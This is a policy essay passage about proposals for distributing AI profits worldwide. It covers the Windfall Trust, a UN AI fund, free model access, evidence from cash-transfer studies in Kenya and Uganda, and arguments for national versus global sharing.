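The Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from technology. The early plan was a fund in which everyone in the world would hold a share from birth. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the fund would pay the most vulnerable people first and gradually build a minimum income for everyone. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

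Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, thinks the windfall clause is too weak to finance the fund, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. She considers three alternatives: shares in AI companies, taxes that governments partly pass on, and a requirement that large firms contribute when they use AI to replace many workers. AI developers would enforce this requirement by cutting off access for firms that don't contribute. This would work only if all developers cooperated, since any one of them could win customers by waiving the requirement. Her model for secure payments is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, unlike Alaska's, which politicians can reduce.

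The Windfall Trust now mainly helps governments prepare. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a policy accelerator. In August 2026 it received one of 14 OpenAI grants totalling $1 million, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The trust will use the grant to expand its working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU and Latin America and to start one on international coordination. This work is useful, but the original idea still has no source of money, and a company that might one day have to pay is helping to fund the research.

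A windfall clause is a contractual commitment, so it can name beneficiaries anywhere in the world without a treaty or a vote in any parliament. For people abroad, this is its main advantage over a tax, because they have no vote in the countries where AI companies pay tax. They would have no say in the contract either, unless the body distributing the money gave them one.

**The UN fund.** In September 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) explains what poor countries lack, including computing power, local-language data, reliable electricity and trained staff. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The report sorts countries into five levels and recommends that countries at the lowest level start with a little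 local computing power and rent the rest.

In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). That would buy about ten supercomputers like Britain's Isambard-AI, with nothing left for training or electricity. The fund would help countries use AI but would not compensate workers who lose their jobs to it. Contributions are voluntary, and donors could offer computing credits instead of cash, which would tie poor countries to the donors' products.

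**Free or cheap models.** OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT. In November 2025 it made one of its paid plans free in India for a year. The benefit of access can be large. In a 2025 World Bank study in Nigeria, pupils who used an AI tutor after school for six weeks learned as much as they normally would in one and a half to two years. But teachers guided the sessions and the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the AI accounts for only part of the gain. Results were less encouraging when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Profits and revenue rose by about 15% among those who had been doing well, but fell by about 8% among those who had been struggling. Access also doesn't provide an income, and a company can raise its price or withdraw a free service at any time.

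### Cash for the world's poorest tenth

An international fund with $100 billion a year, about half of current foreign aid, could give each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people $12 a year. If it paid only the poorest tenth, each person would receive $120 a year, or $600 for a household of five. It could instead give each household in that group a single payment of $1,000, and would reach all of them in about 20 months. Delivery costs would reduce these amounts. Divided the same way, revenue from the five digital services taxes would come to 42 cents per person worldwide, or about $4 for each person in the poorest tenth.

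Good evidence on payments of about $1,000 comes from Kenya, where a programme gave that amount to more than 10,500 poor households in villages that researchers chose at random. Dennis Egger and colleagues reported in 2022 that recipients consumed more and that their neighbours gained too, because recipients spent money at local businesses. Each dollar given raised local income by about $2.50, and prices hardly rose. A follow-up study in 2025 found that infant deaths fell by almost half. A worldwide programme might raise prices more if businesses could not expand quickly enough to meet demand.

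The form of the payment also matters. In another Kenyan experiment, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared a lump sum, two years of monthly payments and a promise of 12 years of monthly payments. None made people work less overall. After two years, the lump sum and the 12-year promise had done more to help people start businesses than the two-year payments. A fund that depended on volatile AI profits would struggle to promise 12 years of payments.

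Cash does not always raise earnings permanently. Christopher Blattman and colleagues followed young Ugandans who had received grants of about $400 each to start a trade. After four years the recipients earned 38% more than a comparison group, but after nine years that group had caught up. Cash payments also cannot replace an export industry that has lost its customers to AI.

### The case for national or global sharing

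Supporters of national sharing point out that governments already have the means to collect taxes and pay benefits, and that voters can remove them if they do it badly, whereas a world fund would have no electorate. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that people owe one another economic equality only as members of the same state, because a state forces its laws on them in their own name. On this view, Americans should help foreigners in desperate need but don't owe them an equal share of AI profits. Charles Beitz had argued in 1979 that trade and investment already bind countries into a single system of cooperation, so principles of fair distribution should apply across borders.

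AI adds to the arguments on Beitz's side. An AI catastrophe would not stop at the borders of the countries that earn the profits, and people everywhere wrote the text that developers train their models on. Yelizarova bases a global dividend partly on this shared contribution. But it is a weak basis for paying the poorest first, since many of them have written little online. The best argument for paying them first is that they need the money most.

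If Senator Sanders's proposed fund sent a tenth of its $350 billion yearly payout to the poorest tenth of the world's people, each of them would receive $42, and each American would receive $918 instead of $1,020. The loss would be about 0.1% of income for an American living on $80,000 a year, while the gain would be about 4% for someone living on $1,000.

Voters may still refuse to share the gains with other countries. In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on aid. In 2024 the average was 0.33%, and only four countries reached the target. Donors would be more likely to share AI profits globally if they got something in return, such as poorer countries' participation in a safety agreement. As with a windfall clause, a share would also be easier to promise before the profits arrive.
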